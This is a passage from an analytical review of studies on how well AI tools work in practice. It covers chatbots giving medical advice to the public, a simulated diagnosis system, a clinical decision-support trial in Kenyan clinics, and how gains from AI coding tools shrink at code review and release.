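*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache on a night out. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to respond to one or two scenarios as if they were at home with the symptoms.

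The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each had to consult a different language model at least once: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The comparison group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group provided 600 responses.

To see what the models could do without a human user, Bean and colleagues also gave them the full scenarios directly:

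| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the best course of action, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using a chatbot did much worse than the models alone. Whichever model they used, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The comparison group, who used their usual methods, chose the best course of action about as often but were clearly better at naming conditions. Their odds of naming a relevant one (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of up to 48%.

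The models were worse at recommending a course of action than at naming conditions, and the course of action matters more to a sick person. Llama 3 alone was not distinguishably better at it than the people using the model, so part of the disappointing result on that question comes from the models themselves. On naming conditions, however, the models were nearly always right when they had all the facts, and most of the loss in accuracy came from the exchange between the model and the person.

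### How the right answer got lost

Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition appeared in 95% of the models' own answers, 69% of conversations and at most 34.5% of participants' final answers. A participant can reach a right answer by keeping a right suggestion or by thinking of one independently:

right final answers = (share of conversations with a right suggestion × share of those in which the user keeps it) + (share without one × share of those in which the user finds a right answer anyway)

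Even if every right final answer came from a model's suggestion, participants kept a right suggestion in at most half of the conversations that contained one. If they had described the symptoms perfectly, so that the models did as well in conversation as alone, but still kept only half of the right suggestions, about 48% of their final answers would have been right, roughly level with the comparison group. If they had instead kept every right suggestion they actually received, at least 69% would have been right. Choosing poorly among the suggestions therefore seems to have reduced accuracy more than describing the symptoms badly.

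The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant, which made it hard for participants to choose among them. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 39% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked at random. The models' scores when working alone are also generous, because a model got credit for naming one relevant condition even if it also listed wrong ones.

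Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant added symptoms later in only seven of those. Several people mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the model's replies.

The models made mistakes too. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. Another model recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

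People also differed in how much they trusted the answers. One participant accepted the advice because "the AI seemed pretty confident", while another held back a fact to test the model. Some steered the conversation away from a mistake. Thirty conversations are too few to show how often these things happen.

Standard tests of the models did not predict these problems. The researchers took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while participants using that model scored below 20% on the scenario itself. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than real people did, and they did well on different scenarios than people did.

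The participants were not ill, and they received £2.25 however well they answered. Someone with real symptoms has more reason to read the reply carefully but may also be frightened or in pain, so the loss in real use could be smaller or larger. The scenarios covered common conditions, for which internet search may work particularly well.

Medical training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, although the AI alone outperformed them in both cases.

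### Diagnosis in a simulation

Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors ask about them. MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft, also asks questions. It directs a language model to act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses and choose the next question or test. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and Kelly, 2025) tested it on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each turned into a simulated encounter in which a doctor or an AI system had to gather information before committing to a diagnosis. In this early version of the study, MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, and general doctors diagnosed 20% correctly.

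The final version, published in *Science* in October 2026, used newer models. MAI-DxO was now right in 83% of the cases. Doctors who could use textbooks and internet search were right in 36%, and doctors without them in 22%, according to Park (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24. The system was therefore 3.8 times as accurate as doctors who couldn't look things up, but 2.3 times as accurate as those who could. On a second set of cases, from US emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%.

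The doctors in the comparison were generalists working alone. Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA, notes that specialists or teams of doctors usually handle such difficult cases. The result is strong evidence that MAI-DxO can reason from a patient's findings to a diagnosis better than a lone generalist, but weaker evidence about how much a hospital that already has specialists would gain.

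The simulation also leaves out several steps of ordinary care. The information comes from a published case, so doctors have already examined the patient properly and recorded what they found. In a clinic, patients forget things or describe them vaguely, and a doctor may miss a sign during the examination. Journals also choose difficult and instructive cases, whereas most people who see a doctor have something simpler. A system that does well on rare diseases might order too many tests for these patients.

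More importantly for the gap between trials and practice, the study compared MAI-DxO alone with doctors alone. It cannot show whether doctors who disagreed with the system would change their minds, or whether they would do so only when it was right. Bean and colleagues' findings are a reason for caution, because chatbots looked far more helpful with simulated patients than they were with real people.

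Even a correct diagnosis helps a patient only if it leads to better treatment. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients' health. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

### An automatic second opinion in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested AI in ordinary consultations. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. In February 2024, Penda gave the officers AI Consult, a tool that commented on their notes when they clicked a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored advice that was correct and practical.

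Penda redesigned the tool so that nobody had to ask for help. The new version sends the notes to GPT-4o for review whenever an officer finishes a section, but the officer still makes every decision. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red pop-up marks a serious concern, which the officer has to acknowledge before continuing.

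*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda gave the tool to about half of the officers, chosen at random. Independent doctors reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

In the main seven-week period, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to just under 50%.

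These error rates are very high, and they depend heavily on the reviewers' judgement. When two doctors reviewed the same visit, they agreed only somewhat more often than chance on whether it contained an error. The reviewers also saw only the notes, and AI Consult encouraged officers to write more. By the end of the study, these officers' notes were about a fifth longer than the comparison group's, so some of the improvement may be better record-keeping rather than better care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and all but one of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

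### Getting clinicians to heed the advice

The improvement took time and effort. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% less common with AI Consult and diagnostic errors 6% less common, and neither difference was statistically significant. At the start, officers with the tool left a serious warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as in the comparison group, where the software recorded the warnings but did not display them.

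Some of the reasons were technical. The system often responded after the officer had moved on, so Penda rewrote the software to bring the average response time below three seconds. In earlier testing, the tool checked the notes only when the patient was leaving for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan, and it was awkward to take it back. The first versions also showed too many red warnings about missing details of a patient's history, so Penda made the criteria more lenient.

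Another reason was that some officers wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, too late for any warning to help. From March 2025, Penda coached officers to write notes during the visit, chose a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, and told officers how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. The rate of unresolved warnings fell to 20% among officers with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. Penda did not randomize the coaching, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from coaching rather than from faster software or growing familiarity with the tool.

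Korom and colleagues judged that two deaths during the study were potentially preventable if the officers had seen and followed the system's advice. In the group with AI Consult, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the system produced several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. This was in the first month, when the warnings did not appear reliably, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them. In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain died after the system recorded similar warnings that the officer could not see.

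Visits also took longer with AI Consult, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it, which matters in a busy clinic. But officers seem to have learned from the warnings. The share of visits in which the first check produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, but not in the comparison group. This is more encouraging than the fall in unaided detection in the Polish colonoscopy study, although the officers still had AI Consult when this was measured, and they may partly have learned to write notes that didn't trigger warnings.

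### What happened to the patients

In Korom and colleagues' study, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group and 4.3% in the comparison group said they were not feeling better about a week later. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients for this follow-up. Patients' reports may also be a poor measure of the quality of care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they had come hoping for a prescription.

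A larger study of patients' health followed at the same network. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. NIHR Birmingham BRC, a British research centre that supported the work, describes it as one of the first randomized trials to test whether generative AI improves results for patients.

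The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of 4,693 patients whose officers had AI Consult and 2.0% of 4,654 whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction of the difference probably changed because the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic, for example, treated 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group and 9% of the others. The adjusted estimate is weak evidence of a benefit because it depends so much on the adjustment, and it is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

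The officers' decisions did appear to improve. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and found that the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with AI Consult, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher. But the tool did not clearly change how often officers prescribed antibiotics for fever, or how they diagnosed and treated high blood pressure.

Better decisions can easily have no visible effect on patients' results, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the officer does. Suppose AI Consult prevents a treatment error in 7% of visits, as in the earlier study, and one in 50 of those errors would have led to treatment failure. The tool would then prevent 1.4 failures per 1,000 patients, far too few for this trial to detect. A trial would need about 22,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting even a larger fall in treatment failure,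 from 2.0% to 1.5%, and more if patients of the same officer tend to have similar results.

Fourteen days is also too short for some benefits to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who credits AI Consult with helping her find a possible heart defect in an infant. "That child would have just gone home," she said, and a specialist later confirmed the diagnosis. One case can't establish the average effect, but a missed heart defect might not have counted as a treatment failure within two weeks.

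The comparison may also have understated the tool's benefit. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, and about half of the officers in that study had been using AI Consult. Any who were then assigned to work without it may have kept some of what they had learned.

Officers still did not follow much of the advice. Experts judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed 20% of these warnings, partly followed 57% and ignored 23%. The experts thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were justified in only 28% of cases. The researchers added no incentives to use the tool, so the trial measured the tool's effectiveness in routine care rather than its efficacy when clinicians follow its advice.

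### Newer models and better interfaces

In the British study, the models' advantage disappeared during the conversation, mostly when participants had to choose among the suggestions. AI Consult avoids part of that problem by reading the notes that a trained officer is already writing. In Kenya, officers lost some of the potential gain by leaving warnings unresolved. More may have been lost if better decisions didn't lead to better health, but the trial was too small to show whether that benefit was absent or just undetected. MAI-DxO's results measure performance before any of these steps.

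Newer models mainly improve the models' own answers, which were already strong. Syzov reports that much of MAI-DxO's accuracy comes from the underlying language models, and it did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In Bean and colleagues' study, however, a perfect model would have improved on the models' own answers by only five percentage points. If participants had still lost the same share of that accuracy, their final answers would have improved by less than two points. A newer model could help much more by asking for missing symptoms and giving one clear recommendation. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better models will help real users. Their study and the two in Kenya all used models first released in 2024.

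The evidence for better interfaces is stronger. Penda's redesign extended the tool's coverage from about 60% of visits to nearly all. Later software improvements and coaching halved the rate of unresolved warnings, with no change to the underlying model. It is still unknown whether this makes patients healthier. According to simulations that Agweyu and colleagues cite, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospital admissions or deaths.

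## When later stages of the work cannot keep up

AI Consult improved clinicians' decisions, but a better decision helps a patient only if the later steps of care also go well. Most work passes through several stages. When AI speeds up one stage, finished output rises only as much as the other stages can handle. A stage whose capacity limits the whole process is called a bottleneck. Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because online records show how much work developers complete at each stage.

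### From code to release

A developer changes lines of code, usually in several files, and saves related changes as a commit. One or more commits then go into a pull request, which colleagues review and merge. From time to time, the team packages the project as a release for users, with a new version number.

A team that writes 20 changes a week might have enough reviewers to check 25. An AI tool that doubled the speed of writing would bring the total to 40 changes, but the reviewers could still check only 25. Finished output would rise by 25%, and the other 15 changes would join a queue that grows every week. If the tool made writing ten times as fast, finished output would still rise by only 25%. An experiment that timed only the writing would report a doubling in speed in the first case and a tenfold gain in the second.

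Review is only one of the later stages. An article from the publisher O'Reilly lists product decisions, design reviews, quality checks, compliance and release procedures among the causes of delay for new features long before AI. But the queue for review is easy to see: Josh King, technology chief of the AI firm &above, told LeadDev that a project there used to have three or four pull requests open at a time and now has more than 20.

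### Three generations of coding tools

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how gains shrink from stage to stage. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for storing and sharing code, and combines GitHub's public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used Copilot. The paper compares three generations of tools. The first is autocomplete, meaning the original Copilot of 2022. The second is interactive agents, such as Claude Code, which edit files and run tests while the developer watches. The third is autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, which take a whole task and return a finished pull request.

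Nobody assigned these tools at random, so the researchers used a matched event study, which follows people before and after an event and compares them with similar people who did not experience it. They paired each adopter with a developer who never visibly adopted the tools, had opened a pull request at the same time one year earlier, and had made a similar number of commits in the preceding 11 weeks. They drew the comparison group from a year earlier because many developers who now seem not to use AI may be using it privately.

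They divided each developer's weekly output by that developer's earlier average, then subtracted the match's figure from the adopter's. If an adopter went from 4 commits a week to 10 and the match went from 4 to 6, the effect would be 2.5 minus 1.5, or 100%. The estimates below are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial excitement had passed.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
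|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not separated | +30% |

The study's best-known figures, in the last column, are about 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The researchers calculated these cumulative effects by adding the estimates for the three generations. No group of developers went from using no AI to using all three tools. The autocomplete estimate comes from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the others from people who adopted agents in 2025. Adding is also only one way to combine the estimates. If interactive agents raised commits by 109% from a level that autocomplete had already raised by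 36%, the total increase would be 184% instead of 145%.

The effects of a single generation are therefore easier to interpret. Interactive agents more than doubled commits but raised releases by only 20% (95% confidence interval about 15% to 25%). The researchers did not estimate a separate effect on releases for autonomous agents, because they could not divide a release between a developer and an agent. The 20% therefore includes any releases that autonomous agents made possible.

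The gain does not have to shrink at every step. Autonomous agents increased the number of pull requests more than the number of commits because they open pull requests themselves.

In the last two rows, "projects" are the code repositories a developer contributed to in a week, whether or not anyone finished them. "Releases" are the projects the developer had recently worked on that published a new version that week. The rise in releases is no larger than the rise in projects, so developers may have spread their work over more projects without any of those projects releasing more often. But the two rows describe different people. A percentage change can't be calculated from zero, so the release estimate for agents covers only the roughly one in eight adopters whose projects had published a release in the weeks before.

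The average also hides large differences between products. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code but hardly changed among those who adopted Codex or GitHub's interactive agent. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether this difference comes from the tools or from the people who chose them.

### Checks against bias

Developers may adopt a new tool just as they begin a busy period, and the extra work would look like an effect of the tool. To see how much this matters, the researchers ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account with extra features, were briefly more active but showed no clear long-term effect. People who began using Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, made 23% more commits in the long run.

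Docker may really make developers more productive, so Demirer and colleagues treat 23% as an upper limit on the bias. Subtracting it from the 109% gain for interactive agents leaves 86%, still a very large increase. Docker users also had 12% more releases, and subtracting that from the 20% gain in releases leaves 8%, which is not distinguishable from zero. This is a harsh test, since Docker could well help people publish software, but the gain in coding is far better established than the gain in releases.

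Other checks are reassuring. Adopters and their matches followed similar trends before adoption, and the effects lasted for 30 weeks. Among early users of Claude Code, the effect also grew after Anthropic released a better model, which a burst of activity at adoption would not explain. The autocomplete results are compatible with the randomized trials by Cui and colleagues, though the match is less close than it first appears. The comparable gain in pull requests in this study is 11%, which is well below the trials' estimate of 26% but within their wide confidence interval.

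AI-written code also tends to be wordy, which inflates the number of lines but cannot explain why commits rose so much more than releases. Developers might have split the same work into more commits. The average commit did not get shorter, which is some evidence against this, but not conclusive, because a commit of wordy code can be long and still contain little work.

### Average developers and total output

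All these estimates average individual percentage changes, and that average can differ greatly from the percentage change in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average change is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%.

The gains were largest among the least active developers. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter and by 62% in the most active quarter. In a separate analysis, Demirer and colleagues divided developers into tenths separately for each outcome. In the top tenth, commits rose by 12% and pull requests by 9%, while releases showed no clear change (−0.7%, with an interval of about −5% to 3%). If these developers produce a large share of all software, total releases rose by much less than 20%.

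Activity across GitHub as a whole did speed up, however. Merged pull requests and new public projects had grown steadily since 2019, and both rose well above that trend from early 2025. Pull requests rose more, as expected if gains shrink at later stages. These totals include people who started programming because of AI, so they do not measure how much more each developer produced.

### Private code in 718 companies

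The GitHub study covers only public code. The researchers estimate that their method finds 24% of the people who use GitHub's autonomous agent, because the rest use it only on private projects. For the users it finds, the method captures 73% of their use of the agent. Companies also organise their work differently from volunteers, with deadlines, paid reviewers and managers who decide what to build.

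Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, fill much of this gap. They analysed about 300 million work records from 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026, and compared companies that introduced AI coding tools early with those that introduced them later or never. Agents increased lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These effects are smaller than those on GitHub, partly because the study also counted people who did not use the tools.

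The records also include when a company finished a task and put the code into use. The numbers of finished tasks and projects both rose slightly, but neither increase was distinguishable from zero. For agents, the estimates rule out a gain of more than 12% but not one of 10%, so perhaps half of the increase in coding reached finished output, or none did.

Counting tasks would understate output if developers had begun taking on bigger ones. To check this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer. They found no sign that the average predicted time had changed.

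Code review was the clearest obstacle. After companies introduced agents, reviewers wrote more comments and a larger share of changes needed revision. Review times rose by 49% and requests for revision nearly doubled, according to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a report on the study by the French site Developpez. A longer queue alone would slow reviews, but it would not increase the share of changes that needed revision. That increase suggests that agents' code was worse on average, or that reviewers trusted it less. Either way, each extra change took more of the reviewers' time than an ordinary one.

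This study was not randomized either, and it assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar paths. Still, it used different data and a different method from the GitHub study, and also found that coding rose by more than finished work.

### A formula for bottlenecks

The invented team could do only 25 reviews a week, so code beyond that limit was worthless. Real bottlenecks are usually less rigid, since a reviewer can skim, or a well-written description can make checking easier. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of 0.25 means that if review becomes 10% more expensive relative to code, companies use only about 2.5% less review per unit of code. At zero, the two inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra units of one are useless without the other. Below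 1, the scarcer input limits output however plentiful the other becomes.

Demirer and colleagues use this idea in a model of software production. Each stage combines work from the previous stage with effort at the current one. Either people supply that effort, or AI does and people check the result. Unchecked AI output contributes nothing unless AI is good enough to need no checking. The researchers estimate that the elasticity between incoming work and effort is 0.25.

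A simple example with two equally important inputs shows what this number implies. Let A be the amount of code and H the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, both equal to 1 before AI arrives. With an elasticity of 0.25, finished output Y is:

Y = (½A^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

With an elasticity of 0.25, the exponent is (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If AI doubles the code while human effort stays at 1, A^−3 falls from 1 to 0.125. The bracket is then 0.0625 + 0.5 = 0.5625, and Y is 1.21. With ten times the code, the first term is almost zero and Y is 1.26. The bracket cannot fall below 0.5 however much code there is, so Y cannot exceed the cube root of 2, which is also 1.26 to two decimal places.

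| Code (A) | Later stages (H) | Change in finished output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | +21% |
| 10 | 1 | +26% |
| Unlimited | 1 | at most +26% |
| 10 | 2 | +151% |
| 10 | 10 | +900% |

In the last two rows, AI also takes over part of the human stage. Once code is plentiful, doubling the capacity of the later stages nearly doubles output, from 1.26 to 2.51. If AI makes both stages ten times as productive, output rises tenfold and the bottleneck disappears. The 26% limit therefore applies to AI that only writes code, not to AI that can also reliably review, test and release it.

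The limit also assumes that people do not change how they spend their time, which Demirer and colleagues acknowledge is a significant simplification. Suppose a developer splits the week equally between writing code and the later stages, and AI makes the writing ten times as fast. If the developer keeps the same schedule, output rises by 26%. Under the same formula, the best schedule is to spend about 15% of the week on writing and the rest on the later stages, which roughly doubles output. This shift is possible only if the same person can do both kinds of work, so a team whose reviews all depend on one senior engineer cannot make it so easily.

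The result is very sensitive to the elasticity. With equal weights, unlimited code can add at most 26% at an elasticity of 0.25, 100% at 0.5 and 700% at 0.75. At 1 or above there is no limit. Economists call this the weak-link argument, and some also use it to forecast economic growth, where a small error in the elasticity matters just as much.

### How well the estimate holds up

The value of 0.25 comes from the autocomplete results alone, because autocomplete helps only with writing code and leaves all later stages to people. Demirer and colleagues took the 228% increase in lines as the starting point and looked for the elasticity and the weights that best reproduced the gains at the other five stages. They assumed that both were the same at every stage. The best fit gave a weight of 0.75 to incoming work and 0.25 to effort at the current stage:

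growth at the next stage = (0.75 × G^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Here G is the factor by which output grew at the stage before. For autocomplete, G starts at 3.28. Applying the formula five times gives the middle column of this table:

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, formula | Docker, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | starting point | +183% |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +68% |
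| Commits | +36% | +30% | +23% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +22% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +4% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +12% |

The formula fits fairly well, but a formula with two adjustable numbers can easily fit five values that mostly decline. A more troubling problem is that Docker's effects start at a similar level to autocomplete's and decline similarly. Demirer and colleagues write that the non-AI tools have much smaller effects at every stage, which is true compared with agents but not with autocomplete. Bottlenecks could also explain Docker's decline, since reviewers have no more time when the extra code comes from people. But so could a busy period at the time of adoption, if developers write a lot of code that never leads to a release. The researchers call their model highly stylized and the evidence from it suggestive. The data support the conclusion that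 code and later effort are hard to substitute for each other, but 0.25 is a rough value.

If the fitted formula is right, unlimited code alone would raise releases by 9.5%, barely more than the 9.1% for autocomplete. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so they must also have helped at later stages, unless the formula does not apply to the people who adopted them. Files, commits and pull requests all rose far more than the formula predicts from the extra code alone, which points to the same conclusion.

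AI affects finished output more when it helps closer to the end of the process. According to the same formula, doubling the amount of code raises releases by 8%, while doubling the number of completed pull requests raises them by 25%, because only two more stages follow. A tool that modestly speeds up testing or review could therefore be worth more than one that greatly speeds up writing code.

Companies can also reorganise the later stages. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, by the programmer Luu, describes a chip company that did not review code by default because it trusted its tests. Engineers asked for a review only when something seemed especially tricky, and fewer than one serious bug a year reached users. The company had specialists in testing, so others could not expect the same result just by dropping review. But companies can reconsider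 whether a person needs to review every change when doing so takes too much time.

### More apps, but no more use

A release is still not the end of the process, because software is useful only if somebody uses it. Demirer and colleagues counted new products in four online stores, leaving out those made by Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung:

| Store | New products per month before agents | Most recent figure |
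|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 (April 2026) |
| Google Play | about 42,000, after years of decline (January 2025) | about 60,000 (mid-2026) |
| Chrome extensions | about 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 (mid-2026) |
| SourceForge | low and steady | no acceleration |

They then added up how much use each month's new products attracted in their first three months. Apple does not publish downloads, so they counted users' ratings for its store. Total use stayed roughly flat in the Apple and Google stores. It fell among Chrome extensions, where it had already been falling before agents arrived. A larger share of new products also failed to find even a small audience. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from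 18% to 31%.

The researchers conclude that most of the additional products are not reaching users in meaningful numbers. That is fair for the typical new app, but the number of apps that reach users can rise even as their share of new apps falls. If the number of new Apple apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would still have risen by a third. Users would then have had more apps worth trying, even if they spent no more time on apps in total.

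Use may have failed to rise with supply for several reasons, which the data cannot separate. The extra products may be worth little. When an app takes a weekend to build instead of six months, people publish ideas they would once have dropped, and average quality falls. AI may also leave the harder work undone, such as polishing a product and adapting it to what customers want. A larger supply can still be valuable even if its average quality is low. Demirer and colleagues cite a study of Amazon in which the number of new books tripled and average quality fell, but the many niche titles together still benefited readers. They found no such benefit in the app stores.

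The benefits may also take time to appear. Releases increased gradually after developers adopted agents, and the study has barely a year of data on apps made with them. Developers often need several rounds of feedback before a product becomes popular. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar delay in American factories that adopted industrial AI, which at first became less productive and accumulated more half-finished goods, much as software teams accumulate unreviewed code, before gains appeared.

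Or the new apps may be as good as the old ones, but people have not found them. Search results and recommendations can show only so many products, and people have limited time for apps. If the number of apps doubles while the time people spend on them stays fixed, each app gets half as many users on average, even if the apps are just as good. Faster review would not remove this bottleneck, because it would lie outside software production.

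The stores also don't include software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit. None of the data measure quality directly, so a release that fixes a dangerous fault counts the same as one that changes the colour of a button. Following the 2025 apps for several more years would show whether their use catches up. An experiment in which a store promoted randomly chosen new apps would show whether people want them once they know about them.

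## Whether gains fade or grow with time

Most of the experiments described so far lasted between half an hour and a few months, so they measured how much AI helped people soon after they got it. A year later, the effect could be smaller or larger. At least five processes can change it, and several may be at work at once:

| Process | Likely effect on the gain | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
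| Novelty wears off | Falls after the first weeks | People use the tool less |
| Costs build up | Falls even if use stays the same | Code becomes harder to change, or repairs take more time |
| Users gain skill | Rises with practice | Experienced users gain more than new users on the same tasks with the same model |
| The organization changes how it works | Rises late, perhaps after a dip | Gains follow new procedures, such as a different way of reviewing code |
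| AI models improve | Rises after new releases | New and experienced users improve at the same time |

### Two months of extra speed

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, the AI code editor that most developers in the METR trial used. The researchers identified these projects by the presence of a Cursor settings file. They compared them with projects that lacked the file but had the same main programming language and a similar history of activity.

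In the first month, the projects with Cursor had 55% more commits than expected without it and added three to five times as many lines of code. In the second month, they had 14.5% more commits. After that, neither measure was clearly above the expected level.

An average over the whole period would have hidden this pattern, because a large, brief gain can produce a similar average to a modest, lasting one. The projects added 29% more lines on average after adopting Cursor. The researchers averaged logarithms, and by that method, four times as many lines in one month followed by six months of no effect averages out to an increase of about 22%.

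The effects on quality lasted. Software that scans code for likely faults gave 30% more warnings, and the total complexity score, which measures how hard the code is to follow, was 42% higher. Much of this came from having more code. For a given amount of code, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings but raised complexity by about 9%.

Complicated code is slower to change, and projects added fewer lines after their complexity or warnings had risen. But this effect is too weak to explain the lost speed on its own. The researchers estimate that complexity would have to triple, or warnings increase fivefold, to cancel the boost from Cursor.

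The researchers also think many developers tried Cursor eagerly, became frustrated and used it less. The gain did persist in months when someone changed the project's Cursor settings, but this only weakly supports their explanation. Changing the settings takes a commit, so the check leaves out every month in which nobody worked on the project.

A gain can also fade in a project without fading for the developer. Demirer and colleagues tracked developers instead of projects and found that the increase in coding lasted for 30 weeks after they adopted agents. The developers also worked on more projects, so some of the extra effort may have gone into those other projects. Different tools could also explain the contrast, since the Cursor data end in August 2025 and cover the earliest versions of its agent.

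### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results using 196,212 pull requests and records of AI use for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Conditions at the company were unusually favourable for AI, with many new projects and no limit on how much developers could use the tools.

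In early 2025, active developers opened 21.2 pull requests a month on average. In April 2026, ten months after the order, they opened 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts only merged pull requests and includes engineers who produced none, rose to 2.31 times its earlier level.

Output barely changed when the order went out. It rose when each developer began using AI, and it was higher among those who went on to use AI a lot. To estimate these effects, the researchers compared each developer's output with the same person's earlier output, and used colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months to allow for company-wide trends. Their preferred model is:

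log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + month effect + a × AI + b × log(1 + L) + error

AI equals 1 in months when the developer used an AI tool and 0 otherwise. L is the number of lines AI had written for that developer by the end of the previous month. The estimate of a is about 0.11, so starting to use AI multiplied output by e^0.11, or 1.12. The estimate of b is 0.025. At the amount of use developers had accumulated by April 2026, the two terms add up to 0.38, so output was e^0.38, or 1.46, times its earlier level.

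Much of the gain came early, although "accumulated use" suggests gradual growth. These figures imply that a typical developer had very roughly 50,000 AI-written lines by April 2026. Because a logarithm rises fastest at the start, the model predicts 1.33 times the earlier output after only the first 1,000 lines, which a coding agent can write within days. Month-by-month tracking shows a similar pattern, with developers' output at 1.32 times the earlier level three months after they started, 1.27 times at six months and 1.41 times at nine.

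### Practice, heavier use or better models

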